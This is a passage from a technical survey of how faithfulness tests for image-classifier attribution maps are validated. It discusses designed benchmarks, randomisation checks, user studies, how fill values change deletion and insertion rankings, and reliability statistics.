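A more recent version of the grid game allows a direct comparison with deletion. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) tested 12 attribution methods on four convolutional networks and a vision transformer. Tiny changes to an image can greatly alter its map, so they made each map for 100 noisy copies of the image and kept only the pixels that reliably ranked among the highest. They then measured the share of these pixels in the correct cell.

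When Anani and colleagues computed plain gradients and Guided Backprop at the final layer of ResNet18, the pixels they kept were no more likely than chance to be in the correct cell. Yet deleting pixels chosen the same way from ordinary photographs sharply reduced the classifier's confidence. Deletion therefore gave a good score to maps that seem to contain almost no information about where the evidence was. Anani and colleagues suggest that these maps contain a regular grid-like pattern, and that removing it from a photograph disrupts the classifier even though the pattern doesn't identify the relevant regions. The experiment was small, with 100 photographs and 100 grids, but it shows the failure that critics of deletion had predicted.

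RISE was among the best methods in this study, and its localization was nearly perfect when only the top 10% of pixels were counted. This probably conflicts with the earlier result because Rao and colleagues counted every positive score, whereas Anani and colleagues counted only the top pixels. Nearly every pixel in a RISE map gets a positive score, so a large part of the total can fall outside the target cell even if all the highest scores are inside it. Even when part of the correct answer is known, researchers evidently still have to decide how to compare a map with it.

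### AttributionLab

Designing the images so that one class always contains squares and another always contains circles does not guarantee that a faithful map will mark the shapes, because a network can reach perfect accuracy with only some of the available clues. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on two images, each with one object in the centre and another at the edge. The network classified both correctly. It still did so when shown only the edge objects, but with only the centre objects it was right half the time, which is no better than guessing. A map that marked both objects would therefore have misrepresented the network, even though it matched the designers' intentions.

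They therefore designed the network as well and set its weights by hand. Its main task is to name the most common colour among several coloured patches on a dark grey background. It relies on ReLU, a standard operation that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. For whole numbers, the following expression equals 1 if x is greater than i, and 0 otherwise:

I_{>i}(x) = ReLU( ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1) )

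The difference between two such expressions gives a detector that equals 1 only if x is exactly N:

I_N(x) = ReLU( I_{>N−1}(x) − I_{>N}(x) )

Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and the network checks all three against a target colour (R, G, B):

C(r, g, b) = ReLU( I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2 )

If all three values match, the sum is 3 and C equals 1. If only two match, C equals 0. Later layers add up C over the whole image, so the logit for orange is the number of orange pixels. Every orange pixel counts equally towards "orange", pixels of the other target colours count against it because of the softmax, and background pixels have no effect.

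Zhang and colleagues compare each map with this known answer by calculating precision and recall. If a_j is the map's score for pixel j, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and g_j is the correct value, then

precision = Σ_j |a_j · g_j| / Σ_j |a_j|

recall = Σ_j |a_j · g_j| / Σ_j |g_j|

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the map's total attribution that falls on relevant pixels. Recall is low if the map's scores for relevant pixels are too small. A method passes if its F1 is at least 0.5.

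| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | passes differences from a reference image back through the layers | passes without regard to sign, fails on positive or negative evidence alone |
| LIME | switches patches of the image on and off | passes or fails depending on the software that draws the patches |
| Integrated Gradients | averages gradients along a path | fails with a black reference, passes with the background colour |
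| Occlusion | slides a covering square over the image | fails with a black square, passes with the background colour |
| Grad-CAM | weights the last convolutional grids | passes on positive evidence |
| Information Bottleneck Attribution | adds noise to limit what the classifier can use | passes on positive evidence |
| Extremal Perturbation | searches for a region that preserves the output | passes on positive evidence, with low precision |

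The last three methods produce smooth maps that show only positive evidence, so Zhang and colleagues compared them with a smoothed version of the correct map. LIME failed with one older segmentation algorithm, narrowly passed with another, and did best with SAM, a large pretrained segmentation network.

The result for Integrated Gradients is less useful as a guide to choosing a reference image than it looks. The method failed with a black reference, even though the background, with a value of 20 in all three colour channels, is barely distinguishable from black. It succeeded when the reference matched the background colour, but Integrated Gradients gives a score of zero to any pixel that is the same in the image and the reference, so this choice automatically left the whole background blank. A natural photograph has no colour that would do the same.

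F1 is also stricter in one respect than deletion and insertion. Suppose 100 pixels are relevant, and a map gives one of them a score of 1, the other 99 a score of 0.2, and everything else 0. The map ranks every relevant pixel above every irrelevant one, and its precision is 1. But its recall is 0.21, so its F1 is 0.34 and it fails.

### Checking the removal scores against a known answer

Because Zhang and colleagues know the correct maps, they can also check how well faithfulness tests rank attribution methods. They ranked the methods by F1 on positive evidence and compared that ranking with the ones from insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-n, which removes random sets of pixels. They used two versions of the network. One ignores any colour it wasn't built to detect. The other has extra channels that respond to unfamiliar colours and connect at random to the later layers, to imitate a trained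 network's unpredictable behaviour on out-of-distribution images. The table shows each test's Spearman correlation with the correct (F1) ranking.

| Network | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores unfamiliar colours | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Reacts unpredictably to unfamiliar colours | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

These figures are evidence about validity, unlike most of the correlations in studies of photographs. When the network reacted to unfamiliar colours, the insertion ranking was unrelated to the correct one. Even when the network didn't react to them, insertion and deletion were only moderately accurate, so distribution shift can't be the only problem.

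However, part of the disagreement may come from F1 itself. Insertion and deletion would give the highest possible score to the map in the example above, which fails on F1. Sensitivity-n, which uses the values of the scores as F1 does, agreed with F1 best. It is also unclear how closely the random connections resemble a trained network's response to a blacked-out patch. If real networks respond less erratically, the removal scores could be more accurate on photographs than the bottom row suggests.

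Zhang and colleagues then studied a VGG16 trained on ImageNet, but only inspected example maps. DeepSHAP gave positive and negative scores to neighbouring pixels of similar colour on the same object, as it had in the designed setting. Changing the reference made Integrated Gradients highlight different objects. These examples show that the same behaviours occur in a real network, but not that the maps are wrong, and Zhang and colleagues concede that they cannot tell which pixels VGG16 uses.

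### FunnyBirds

*FunnyBirds* (2023) combines designed images with an ordinary trained network. The dataset has 50,500 computer-generated pictures of birds from 50 invented species, and 500 of the pictures are for testing. Each bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail, and the species differ in these parts. Researchers can remove a part from the scene instead of painting over it, which leaves no black patch or blurred hole.

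Every complete bird in *FunnyBirds* has all five parts, so removing a part cannot turn a bird into a valid example of another class. If some species naturally had no tail, removing another bird's tail might do that.

Researchers who design the parts of an image still do not know which ones a trained network uses, as the experiment with the central and edge objects shows. They have to remove a part and observe the effect, much as they do with photographs, although the removal is cleaner. The two-wheels problem also remains, for example when a network can recognise a species from either its beak or its tail. The dataset tests maps at the level of whole parts, on the assumption that people think in concepts rather than pixels, so it is less useful for testing a map's fine detail.

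### The weight-randomisation test

Another approach works with any trained network and assumes only that a correct map should depend on what the network has learned. In a test proposed in 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. A method whose maps hardly change may be detecting little more than edges in the photograph.

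The test is useful for exposing such methods, but researchers have also used it to rank the others, assuming that a bigger change is better. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue against this ranking in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They compared the randomisation test with a removal test on the first 1,000 ImageNet validation images, using three convolutional networks. The removal test replaced the 30 highest-scoring squares of each photograph with blurred copies. Guided Backprop did worse than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients on randomisation, but substantially better on removal. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation also beat the gradient methods on removal.

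One reason for this is the way researchers measure the change. They usually use structural similarity, which compares two maps one small patch at a time and includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the scores in the two patches, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. If both maps are random noise, the covariance is about zero, so the whole factor is close to zero and the maps count as very different. A method that produced new random numbers every time would get an excellent result. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which helps to explain why plain gradients do so well.

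The other reason is that randomising the upper layers leaves some of a network's behaviour unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the grass cannot affect the output before or after randomisation, and a faithful map should leave it blank both times. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay important. If one group of units is ten times as active as another group of the same size, then by a theorem in the paper, the chance that the weaker group outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger one is at most about 3% under random weights. Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of ResNet34 and found that the logits before and after were still clearly correlated, because connections that skip the layer carried much of the information past it. The maps should stay similar in that case.

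Binder and colleagues recommend using the randomisation test only to check whether a map responds to the weights at all. This seems right, and it affects how to read the result for Ra-NEM, whose maps changed almost completely when Møller and colleagues randomised the classifier. Ra-NEM passed, but a method whose maps changed less might be just as faithful. Binder and colleagues had some stake in the question, since several of them had introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, which does badly when methods are ranked by this test. They also treat a removal test as the better guide in their comparison, although they admit that altered photographs make it imperfect. The argument about noise doesn't depend on either point.

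### Whether designed tests carry over to photographs

The main reply to this argument is that a method that succeeds in a designed setting may not succeed on a trained classifier and a photograph. Zhang and colleagues largely accept this and present AttributionLab as a one-sided test. Many attribution methods are said to work for a broad class of networks. Failure on a single network is enough to refute such a claim, whereas a pass proves little. A designed setting can therefore rule out methods, but it cannot show which of the remaining ones is the most faithful on ResNet50.

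Even a method's failure on a designed network carries over to trained networks only if the designed network is representative of them. AttributionLab's colour detector responds only when a value is within one step of its target, on a scale from 0 to 255, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere else. Trained networks generally respond more gradually, so a gradient method could fail on the detector because of its abrupt response and still work reasonably well on an ordinary network. The design also has no transformer version.

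The correct map for a photograph is hard to define because features work in combination, as when a classifier needs only one of two wheels. AttributionLab avoids this by making each pixel add the same amount to its logit. Its correct map is easy to write down because the network lacks the interactions that make real classifiers hard to explain. DiFull is more realistic, since it uses real photographs and trained weights, but it shows only which quarter of the image could have mattered. So far, researchers have had to choose between knowing more of the correct map and using networks and images more like the ones they care about.

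### Whether the maps help people

Other researchers avoid the missing answer by asking what people can do with the maps. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, reasoned that someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its output on new images, including its mistakes. They recruited 1,150 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and ran the experiment as follows:

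1. A participant studies five images along with the classifier's prediction for each. Most participants also see an attribution map.
2. The participant predicts the classifier's output for seven new images, without any maps.
3. The participant repeats both steps twice with other images.

Colin and colleagues showed each participant maps from one of six methods, control maps that highlighted eye-catching regions without using the classifier, or no maps. After excluding people who failed attention checks, they had about 240 participants for each of three tasks, or roughly 30 per group. They measured usefulness by dividing the accuracy of a group that saw maps by the accuracy of the group that saw none, and combining the results of the three sessions. A value above 1 means the maps helped.

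In the first task, a classifier distinguished huskies from wolves largely by the background. In the second, a classifier identified two families of plants from their leaves, which untrained people find difficult. The third used a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and two classes it often confused, kit fox and red fox. The model misclassified half of the fox images in the task, so participants could not do well just by naming the correct animal.

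| Maps shown | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | ImageNet foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad gave a statistically significant benefit on the first task, and plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients did so on the second. On the ImageNet task, people who saw no maps predicted the classifier's decisions correctly about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and no group that saw maps did better overall.

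Colin and colleagues then compared usefulness with the deletion score and described the relationship as weak and possibly negative. Some of the least useful methods on the first two tasks had among the best deletion scores. The insertion score and a third faithfulness measure predicted usefulness no better. In his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), Fel concludes more broadly that attribution maps can reveal biases in simple settings but are of little use for understanding models in complex ones.

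That conclusion is broader than the ImageNet experiment supports. The experiment covered only one pair of very similar animals and gave each person only 15 examples to learn from. Colin and colleagues suspect the similarity was the problem. A map shows where the evidence is, but not what the classifier detects there. If a network distinguishes the foxes by the shape of their ears, a perfectly faithful map marks the ears on both, and the viewer still doesn't know which shape indicates a kit fox.

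To test this explanation, the researchers used software that approximates human judgments of similarity to measure how alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The regions were generally more alike in the fox task than in the others, and maps tended to be less useful when the regions were more alike. But no similarity score cleanly separated the maps that helped people from those that didn't. On the leaf task, the regions highlighted by Integrated Gradients had a similarity of 0.411, slightly higher than for any method on the foxes, and those maps still helped people.

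The fox example also shows why usefulness can't replace faithfulness as a standard. A completely faithful map can fail to help anyone, because the classifier relies on faint textures or because the viewer needs to know something other than location. This makes the weak link between usefulness and deletion hard to interpret. Deletion may measure faithfulness poorly, or it may measure it well and these participants may have needed something other than faithfulness. Colin and colleagues could not tell which, because they had no correct maps for the photographs either.

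## Whether the fill value decides the ranking

When researchers remove a pixel they have to put something in its place, and the choice can change which pixels count as most important. Suppose a classifier's score for a class is 4a + 2b, where a and b are the brightness of two pixels on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). In one image a is 0.5 and b is 0.9, so the score is 3.8. Replacing one pixel at a time has the following effects:

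| Fill value | Change in score when a is replaced | Change in score when b is replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | −2.0 | −1.8 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 0 | −0.8 |
| White (1) | +2.0 | +0.2 |

With a black fill, a map that ranks *a* first has a deletion score of 1.85, and a map that ranks *b* first has a score of 1.95. Lower is better, so the first map scores better. With a mid-grey fill, the scores are 3.6 and 3.2, so the second map scores better.

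Replacing pixel i lowers a linear classifier's score by w_i · (x_i − r_i), where w_i is the pixel's weight, x_i its value and r_i the fill. This formula holds for every input, so distribution shift does not cause the reversal in the example. Because the change depends on r_i, a removal test measures how much a pixel matters compared with a particular fill, and both rankings in the example are correct for their own fill.

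Some attribution methods depend on a similar choice, the reference image. For a linear classifier, Integrated Gradients gives pixel i exactly w_i · (x_i − r_i), where r_i is now the pixel's value in the reference image. With a black reference, the method gets the best possible deletion score on a test that fills with black, but it ranks the two pixels in the wrong order for a test that fills with grey.

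### Two propositions about linear classifiers

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem for linear classifiers in general and then for networks trained on ImageNet. The paper uses "baseline" to mean the fill value.

Their first proposition is about a fill of zero. A removed pixel stays removed, so its effect counts at every later step. With d pixels, the sum of the scores after each step is

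d · f(x) − Σ_{k=1}^{d} (d − k + 1) · w_{u_k} · x_{u_k}

where f(x) is the score for the original image and u_k is the pixel removed at step k. The earliest removals have the largest multipliers, so the sum is smallest when the products w · x run from largest to smallest. For a linear classifier, gradient times input, occlusion, RISE and Integrated Gradients with a zero reference all rank pixels by this product, so they share the best possible score. Plain gradients rank by w alone and generally do worse.

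The second proposition is about adding random noise, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, to each removed pixel. Picard and colleagues conclude that plain gradients and SmoothGrad are the best methods in this case because both rank pixels by w, but their proof has a sign error. The noise averages 0.5, so adding it to pixel i changes the model's score by w_i / 2 on average, which is an increase if the weight is positive. The deletion score is better when the model's score falls early or rises late, so the best order starts with the smallest weight. Plain gradients give the reverse order and get the worst possible deletion score.

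In the two-pixel example, adding noise raises the score by an average of 2 for a and 1 for b. Ranking by plain gradients puts a first and gives a deletion score of 5.55, while starting with b gives 5.05. The proposition would hold if the noise were subtracted. If the noise averaged zero, the expected score would never change, so every order would tie. Picard and colleagues extend both propositions to insertion, where the second needs the same correction.

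The error doesn't affect their main point, because the comparison of black and grey fills already shows that the best order depends on the fill. But it removes the theoretical support for the idea that noise favours gradient methods. Their experiments also replace pixels with noise instead of adding noise to them. For a linear classifier, replacing pixels with uniform noise between 0 and 1 has the same average effect as a mid-grey fill.

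### Eleven fills on a trained network

A trained network is not linear, so Picard and colleagues tested the effect of the fill directly. They ran more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet validation images with ResNet50V2, a slightly revised ResNet50. They used the default settings in Xplique for each method and calculated the scores with 11 fills:

| Type of fill | Versions tested |
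|---|---|
| Single colour | zero, the dataset's average colour, its median colour, the photograph's average colour, a random colour |
| Noise | uniform, normal (bell-shaped) |
| Shuffled pixels | from anywhere in the photograph, from nearby |
| Scrambled waves | scrambled strengths, scrambled positions |

The last type uses the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, each with a strength (magnitude) and a position (phase).

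The deletion ranking changed so much with the fill that Picard and colleagues warned that someone could choose a fill to favour a particular method. The insertion ranking was much steadier on ResNet50V2. When they repeated the experiment on a vision transformer, with nine fills and 6,000 maps, the deletion ranking was as unstable as before. The insertion ranking changed with the fill much more than it had for ResNet50V2, and was only slightly steadier than the deletion ranking.

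The paper presents the rankings as charts and gives no figure for how well they agree, so it is hard to know how much of the instability comes from methods with nearly equal scores swapping places. That would matter much less than a good method falling to the bottom. The size of the experiment is also a little unclear, because the paper reports a total of 14,000 maps for ResNet50V2, while 15 methods would produce 30,000 on 2,000 images.

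### Why the insertion ranking is steadier

The insertion ranking depends less on the fill value, but Picard and colleagues argue against preferring insertion for that reason. They suspect that the ranking is steady because most of the score comes from images that are strongly out-of-distribution.

They measured distribution shift with a nearest-neighbour method called Deep-kNN. The classifier turns every image into a list of internal activations. For an altered image x′, the software searches the training images for the one with the most similar activations and records the distance:

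shift(x′) = min_j ‖ h(x′) − h(x_j) ‖

Here h(x) is the list of activations for image x, and x_j is the j-th training image. A large distance means the classifier's activations for the altered image are unlike those for any training image. The measure depends on the classifier, so an image that looks strange to people can still have a small distance.

Picard and colleagues then marked the steps that make up 80% of the area under each curve. For deletion, these were mostly early steps, when the photograph was still nearly intact and the shift was small. For insertion, most of the area came from images with a large shift. They report that 80% of the insertion score is out-of-distribution, but 80% is the cutoff they chose for the area, not a measured result.

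Their explanation is that insertion begins with an image of only the fill, which is unlike any photograph. The best-scoring maps are those that most quickly restore something the classifier can process normally, and these may be the same maps whatever the fill. If so, insertion ranks the methods reliably without being a valid test of faithfulness. This is plausible, but they did not check whether the methods that insertion ranks highest also reduce the shift from normal photographs fastest.

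The comparison may also favor deletion too much, because deletion rankings could depend heavily on altered images even if most of the area comes from nearly intact ones. Only the difference in area between two maps affects their ranking, and nearly intact images can account for a smaller share of that difference than of the area itself. In the goldfish example, the first quarter of the removals contributes 57% of the better map's area but only 31% of the gap between the two maps. Half of the gap comes from the second quarter, when the fish's head is already missing.

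### Removing information without shifting the distribution

Picard and colleagues want a fill to remove the information in a region while keeping the altered image close to the images the classifier was trained on. They measure how much information a fill removes by how far the logits fall as it replaces more of the photograph.

This measure is indirect. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so lowering all 1,000 logits by the same amount could count as lost information without changing any probability.

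By these measures, the existing fills that removed more information also produced a larger distribution shift, and none did well on both. Some fills were not neutral on their own. When Picard and colleagues gave ResNet50V2 images made up entirely of a fill, it confidently assigned several of them to a class. They would expect a truly empty image to produce almost equal logits for every class.

Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the gap with plausible content, so the result still resembles a photograph, but it can restore the evidence that the deletion test removed. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map ranks the snow first, so the test removes it first. The generative model then fills the gap with more snow to match the rest of the photograph, the probability of "husky" barely changes, and the faithful map gets a poor score. If a map ranks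 the dog first, the model may replace the dog with snow, which adds to the evidence for "husky". Picard and colleagues found that two very different maps led to nearly identical reconstructions, and would therefore have had similar deletion scores.

They conclude that the fill should not depend on the photograph. A milder version of the same objection applies to ROAD, which fills with an average of neighbouring pixels, because the average of a patch of snow and its surroundings is still white.

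### A fill made for each classifier

Their own solution is to design one fill for each classifier with feature visualisation, a technique that adjusts an image until it produces chosen activations in a network. Researchers normally use it to find an image that strongly activates some part of the network. Picard and colleagues instead look for one that leaves the penultimate layer, the one before the final classification step, as close to zero as possible:

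φ* = argmin_φ ‖ f_ℓ( F⁻¹( r · e^{iφ} ) ) ‖²

F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which turns waves back into an image, and f_ℓ is the classifier up to the penultimate layer. The software adjusts only the wave positions φ. It keeps the wave strengths r at the dataset average, which helps the image resemble a natural photograph. If the activations reached exactly zero, the logits would equal the last layer's constants, which are the same for every image.

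The resulting fill removed information more efficiently than the existing ones while staying closer to the training distribution. Picard and colleagues also made fills for nine ImageNet classifiers and found that they looked very different, depending on the architecture, the training data and how the developers had altered the training images. A fill that is empty for one classifier may therefore not be empty for another.

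The good result is partly built into the method. Activations near zero produce low logits that vary little, which is close to what the researchers measure as information removal. They also point out that such activations keep the nearest-neighbour distance from being much greater than the length of the smallest activation vector in the training set. A fill that is neutral as a whole image may also not stay neutral when it covers half a photograph, where its edges and textures meet real content.

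A better balance between the two measures does not show that the fill ranks attribution methods more accurately, and Picard and colleagues do not test whether it does. If methods are compared on two classifiers, each classifier would also have its own fill, so a method could change rank because of the fill even if its maps were equally faithful on both.

### Symmetric relevance gain

In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (XAI stands for explainable AI), Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) reached a more hopeful conclusion. They combined five fills, four patch sizes and two ResNet50 models that were trained differently. They ran the resulting 40 versions of the removal test on 100 ImageNet photographs, with six attribution methods and a random ordering.

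Removing the most relevant patches first gave 17 different rankings, and removing the least relevant first gave 23. The table shows how three of the methods ranked with two of the fills. One fill copies patches from a random training photograph, and the other uses a diffusion model for inpainting.

| Rank | Training photograph, most relevant first | Training photograph, least relevant first | Diffusion, most relevant first | Diffusion, least relevant first |
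|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated Gradients | Layer-wise relevance propagation | Layer-wise relevance propagation | Integrated Gradients |
| 2 | Layer-wise relevance propagation | Plain gradients | Plain gradients | Layer-wise relevance propagation |
| 3 | Plain gradients | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients | Plain gradients |

Integrated Gradients ranks either first or last, depending on the combination of removal order and fill value. When the most relevant patches are removed first, changing only the fill value moves it from first to last.

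Blücher and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to how quickly each fill destroys the prediction. Let R be the average area under the probability curve when patches disappear in random order, M the area when the most relevant go first, and L the area when the least relevant go first. They define three scores:

most relevance gain = R − M

least relevance gain = L − R

symmetric relevance gain (SRG) = L − M

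A random ordering scores about zero on all three measures, and higher is better. The first gain can be at most R and the second at most 1 − R. With a harsh fill, R is small because even random removals soon destroy the prediction, so a good map can beat random only slightly when the most relevant patches are removed first. With a gentle fill, R is large, and the same limit applies when the least relevant patches are removed first. The SRG can reach 1 with any fill.

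The measurements fit this account. The methods' scores differed more on the first gain when R was high (correlation 0.88) and more on the second when R was low (−0.92). With the SRG, the 40 tests gave only seven rankings, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring or low-ranked methods. The SRG scores also varied less. For layer-wise relevance propagation, the variance across the 40 tests was 0.0005 for the SRG, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the separate gains.

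The SRG is the insertion score minus the deletion score when both use the same fill. Subtracting R doesn't change the order of the methods, because R is the same for all of them. The ranking is probably steadier because the half of the test where scores can vary more has more influence on the result.

Combining the two halves of the test helps when one is uninformative, but not when different fills imply different orders of importance. In the two-pixel example, the map that ranks a first has an SRG of 0.10 with a black fill and −0.40 with a mid-grey fill. Changing the fill therefore reverses the SRG ranking, just as it reverses the deletion ranking. When the output is a sum of separate pixel effects, both halves always have the same best order, so combining them cannot correct for the fill.

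Blücher and colleagues also tested what happens when an attribution method and the test use the same fill. They used Shapley values, which score a patch by its average effect when added to random selections of the other patches, and which also need a fill for the hidden patches. They made maps with four fills and tested them with the same four. The map made with the same fill as the test had the highest SRG in three cases and was within 0.002 of the highest in the fourth.

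A mismatch lowered the score by at most about 0.07. In their final comparison, the matching version of Shapley values scored 0.47 and the worst version 0.40, still ahead of layer-wise relevance propagation at 0.35. They took this as evidence that the fill does not dominate the result. That is true for the top of this ranking, but plain gradients and Integrated Gradients were only 0.02 apart, and an advantage of 0.07 could easily reorder methods that close.

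Both the type of fill and the number of patches affected the rankings. Blücher and colleagues measured how well each setting predicted whether a test would agree with the most common ranking. When the most relevant patches were removed first, the two settings predicted this equally well (0.57 for both). When the least relevant were removed first, the number of patches predicted it slightly better than the type of fill (0.53 versus 0.41).

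### The attempt to reproduce the SRG result

Picard and colleagues repeated the SRG test on ResNet50V2 with 12 methods and 10 fills. The ranking still depended on the fill, and they describe it as no more stable than the rankings from deletion and insertion alone. They think the earlier result was steadier because Blücher and colleagues had not tested fills that remove a lot of information.

This explanation is doubtful. The earlier study's five fills included patches from a random training photograph, which made the probability of the original class fall steeply. Picard and colleagues could reply that such patches replace the original information with evidence for other classes, so the logits might stay high. The fills from both studies are hard to place on one scale because the two groups measure removal differently. The fills also barely overlap, since both studies used the dataset's average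 colour but the earlier one did not use shuffled pixels or scrambled waves.

They also disagree about inpainting. Blücher and colleagues consider diffusion the most reliable fill because the probability of the original class stayed highest when diffusion replaced random patches. On a vision transformer, its effect on the output and internal activations was very similar to that of leaving the patches out. But the probability could stay high either because the classifier copes well with a real loss of information or because the generative model painted the information back in. The husky example shows why this difference matters. The similarity to dropped patches is better evidence for inpainting, since dropping a patch adds nothing, but it was measured with random removals. Removing what a map targets, when that is the snow, takes out a whole background at once, which random removals rarely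 do.

### Three methods on ConvNeXt

Møller and colleagues also report a stable ranking. They scored three methods on ConvNeXt with three fills, using the same fill for insertion and deletion. The last column gives the scores from their main experiment, which used the same classifier but a blurred canvas for insertion and zeros for deletion. All scores are insertion minus deletion.

| Method | Noise | Zeros | Blur | Blur for insertion, zeros for deletion |
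|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 | 0.468 |
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 | 0.253 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 | 0.332 |

Ra-NEM comes first, RISE second and Integrated Gradients third with every single fill. In the main experiment, however, RISE and Integrated Gradients swap places and differ by 0.079. The choice of fill therefore changes the order even in this small comparison, although Møller and colleagues describe the ranking as stable.

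If both experiments used the same maps and photographs, the difference between the second and last columns is the effect of changing the insertion canvas from zeros to a blur, because the deletion score is the same in both. The blur raises the score of Integrated Gradients by 0.141, changes Ra-NEM's by only 0.002 and lowers RISE's by 0.014. Integrated Gradients tends to produce scattered maps, and its score probably rises because scattered pixels look like noise on a blank canvas, while a blurred canvas supplies the coarse shapes that connect them.

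Ra-NEM's first place is more secure because it leads in all four columns, although its training included all three fills. Its smallest lead over RISE is 0.063, when both halves use a blur.

### How much the choice of methods explains

These studies conflict partly because they compare different numbers of methods. Three methods form only three pairs that could swap places, while seven orderings, including a random one, form 21 and 12 methods form 66. A longer list will usually contain more near-ties, so its order will change more often even if the fill has the same effect on each score. The SRG rankings of Blücher and colleagues differed mainly in the order of neighbouring methods, as we would expect from near-ties.

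Variety among the methods seems to matter at least as much. With only three methods compared, RISE and Integrated Gradients swap order on ConvNeXt, and Integrated Gradients moves from first to last on ResNet50. RISE produces smooth maps and Integrated Gradients produces scattered ones, so a fill can easily suit one better than the other. The six methods that Blücher and colleagues ranked were all variants of gradients or relevance propagation. The propositions of Picard and colleagues cover several methods that hide parts of the image, and these methods use their own fills, which may not match the test's.

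Neither factor fully explains why the SRG was stable in one study and unstable in the other, because the studies also used different fills. Running the 12 methods with both sets of fills and counting how many pairs swap places by more than the sampling error could settle this. On present evidence, the fill can decide the order of methods with similar scores, and sometimes of methods with very different maps, but a method with a large lead can keep it when the fill changes.

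*From Flexibility to Manipulation* treats the choice of settings as a way to attack an evaluation, and shows that innocent-looking changes can greatly alter the results for several methods, models and datasets. It recommends ranking methods across many settings instead of one.

Averaging the scores over several fills is a simpler safeguard, but it gives more weight to fills that produce large gaps between the maps. In the two-pixel example, the map that ranks pixel a first has an average SRG of −0.15 over the black and grey fills, while the other map has 0.15. The grey fill decides this result because its gap is four times as large as the black fill's. Averaging the ranks instead would produce a tie, which is fairer when each fill gives a different map the higher score.

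## Whether different images and different scores agree

Published comparisons usually give each attribution method one score, averaged over all the images. That average doesn't show whether the leading method came first on nearly every image or on barely more than half of them, or whether it would still lead under a different faithfulness score. Several groups have used statistics from psychological testing to measure how much the rankings differ between images and between scores.

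### Three kinds of reliability

Tomsett and colleagues compare the evaluation of attribution methods to a battery of psychological tests. The classifier is the person taking the tests, each attribution method is one test, and each image is an examiner who gives the whole battery. The faithfulness score marks the results. They then look for three kinds of agreement:

- between images: whether a score ranks the methods in the same order on every image
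- between methods: whether the methods' scores rise and fall together from one image to the next
- between scores: whether different faithfulness scores give similar results for the same maps

They measure agreement between images with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. The value is 1 when the rankings agree fully, 0 when they agree only as much as expected by chance, and negative when they disagree systematically. Tomsett and colleagues note that researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable.

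If there are many images and no ties, alpha is almost the same as the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from two randomly chosen images. With only two methods, it is even simpler. Suppose one method beats the other on a share p of the images. Two random images then disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), compared with 0.5 by chance, so

α = 1 − 2p(1 − p) / 0.5 = (2p − 1)²

Alpha is a strict measure of agreement. If one method beats another on 80% of the images, alpha is only 0.36, and it reaches 0.65 only when the method wins on about 90%.

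### The CIFAR-10 experiment

In a 2019 paper, Tomsett and colleagues compared plain gradients, gradient times input, DeepSHAP and deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation), with an edge detector as a control. They used one small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, not ImageNet, and all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

They calculated the AOPC, the pixel-flipping measure, by removing up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels, either most or least relevant first. They also removed pixels one at a time and calculated the correlation between each pixel's relevance and the resulting fall in the output. The table shows alpha for each score.

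| Score | Average-colour fill, four methods | Average-colour fill, with edge detector | Random-colour fill, four methods | Random-colour fill, with edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most relevant first | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| AOPC, least relevant first | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Every value is well below 0.65. Including the edge detector raises alpha in the top row because it ranks low on most images, which makes the rankings more consistent across images. Alpha therefore depends on which methods researchers include, as it did with the three dissimilar maps in the MAS experiment, so values from different studies are hard to compare.

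Scores from different methods agreed more than scores from different images. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, the average correlation between two methods' scores was between 0.47 and 0.67, excluding the edge detector. Some images evidently produce good scores for every method. Maps for frog images, for instance, generally scored better than maps for other classes. An individual map's score therefore depends partly on how easily the classifier's confidence drops for that image, regardless of the map.

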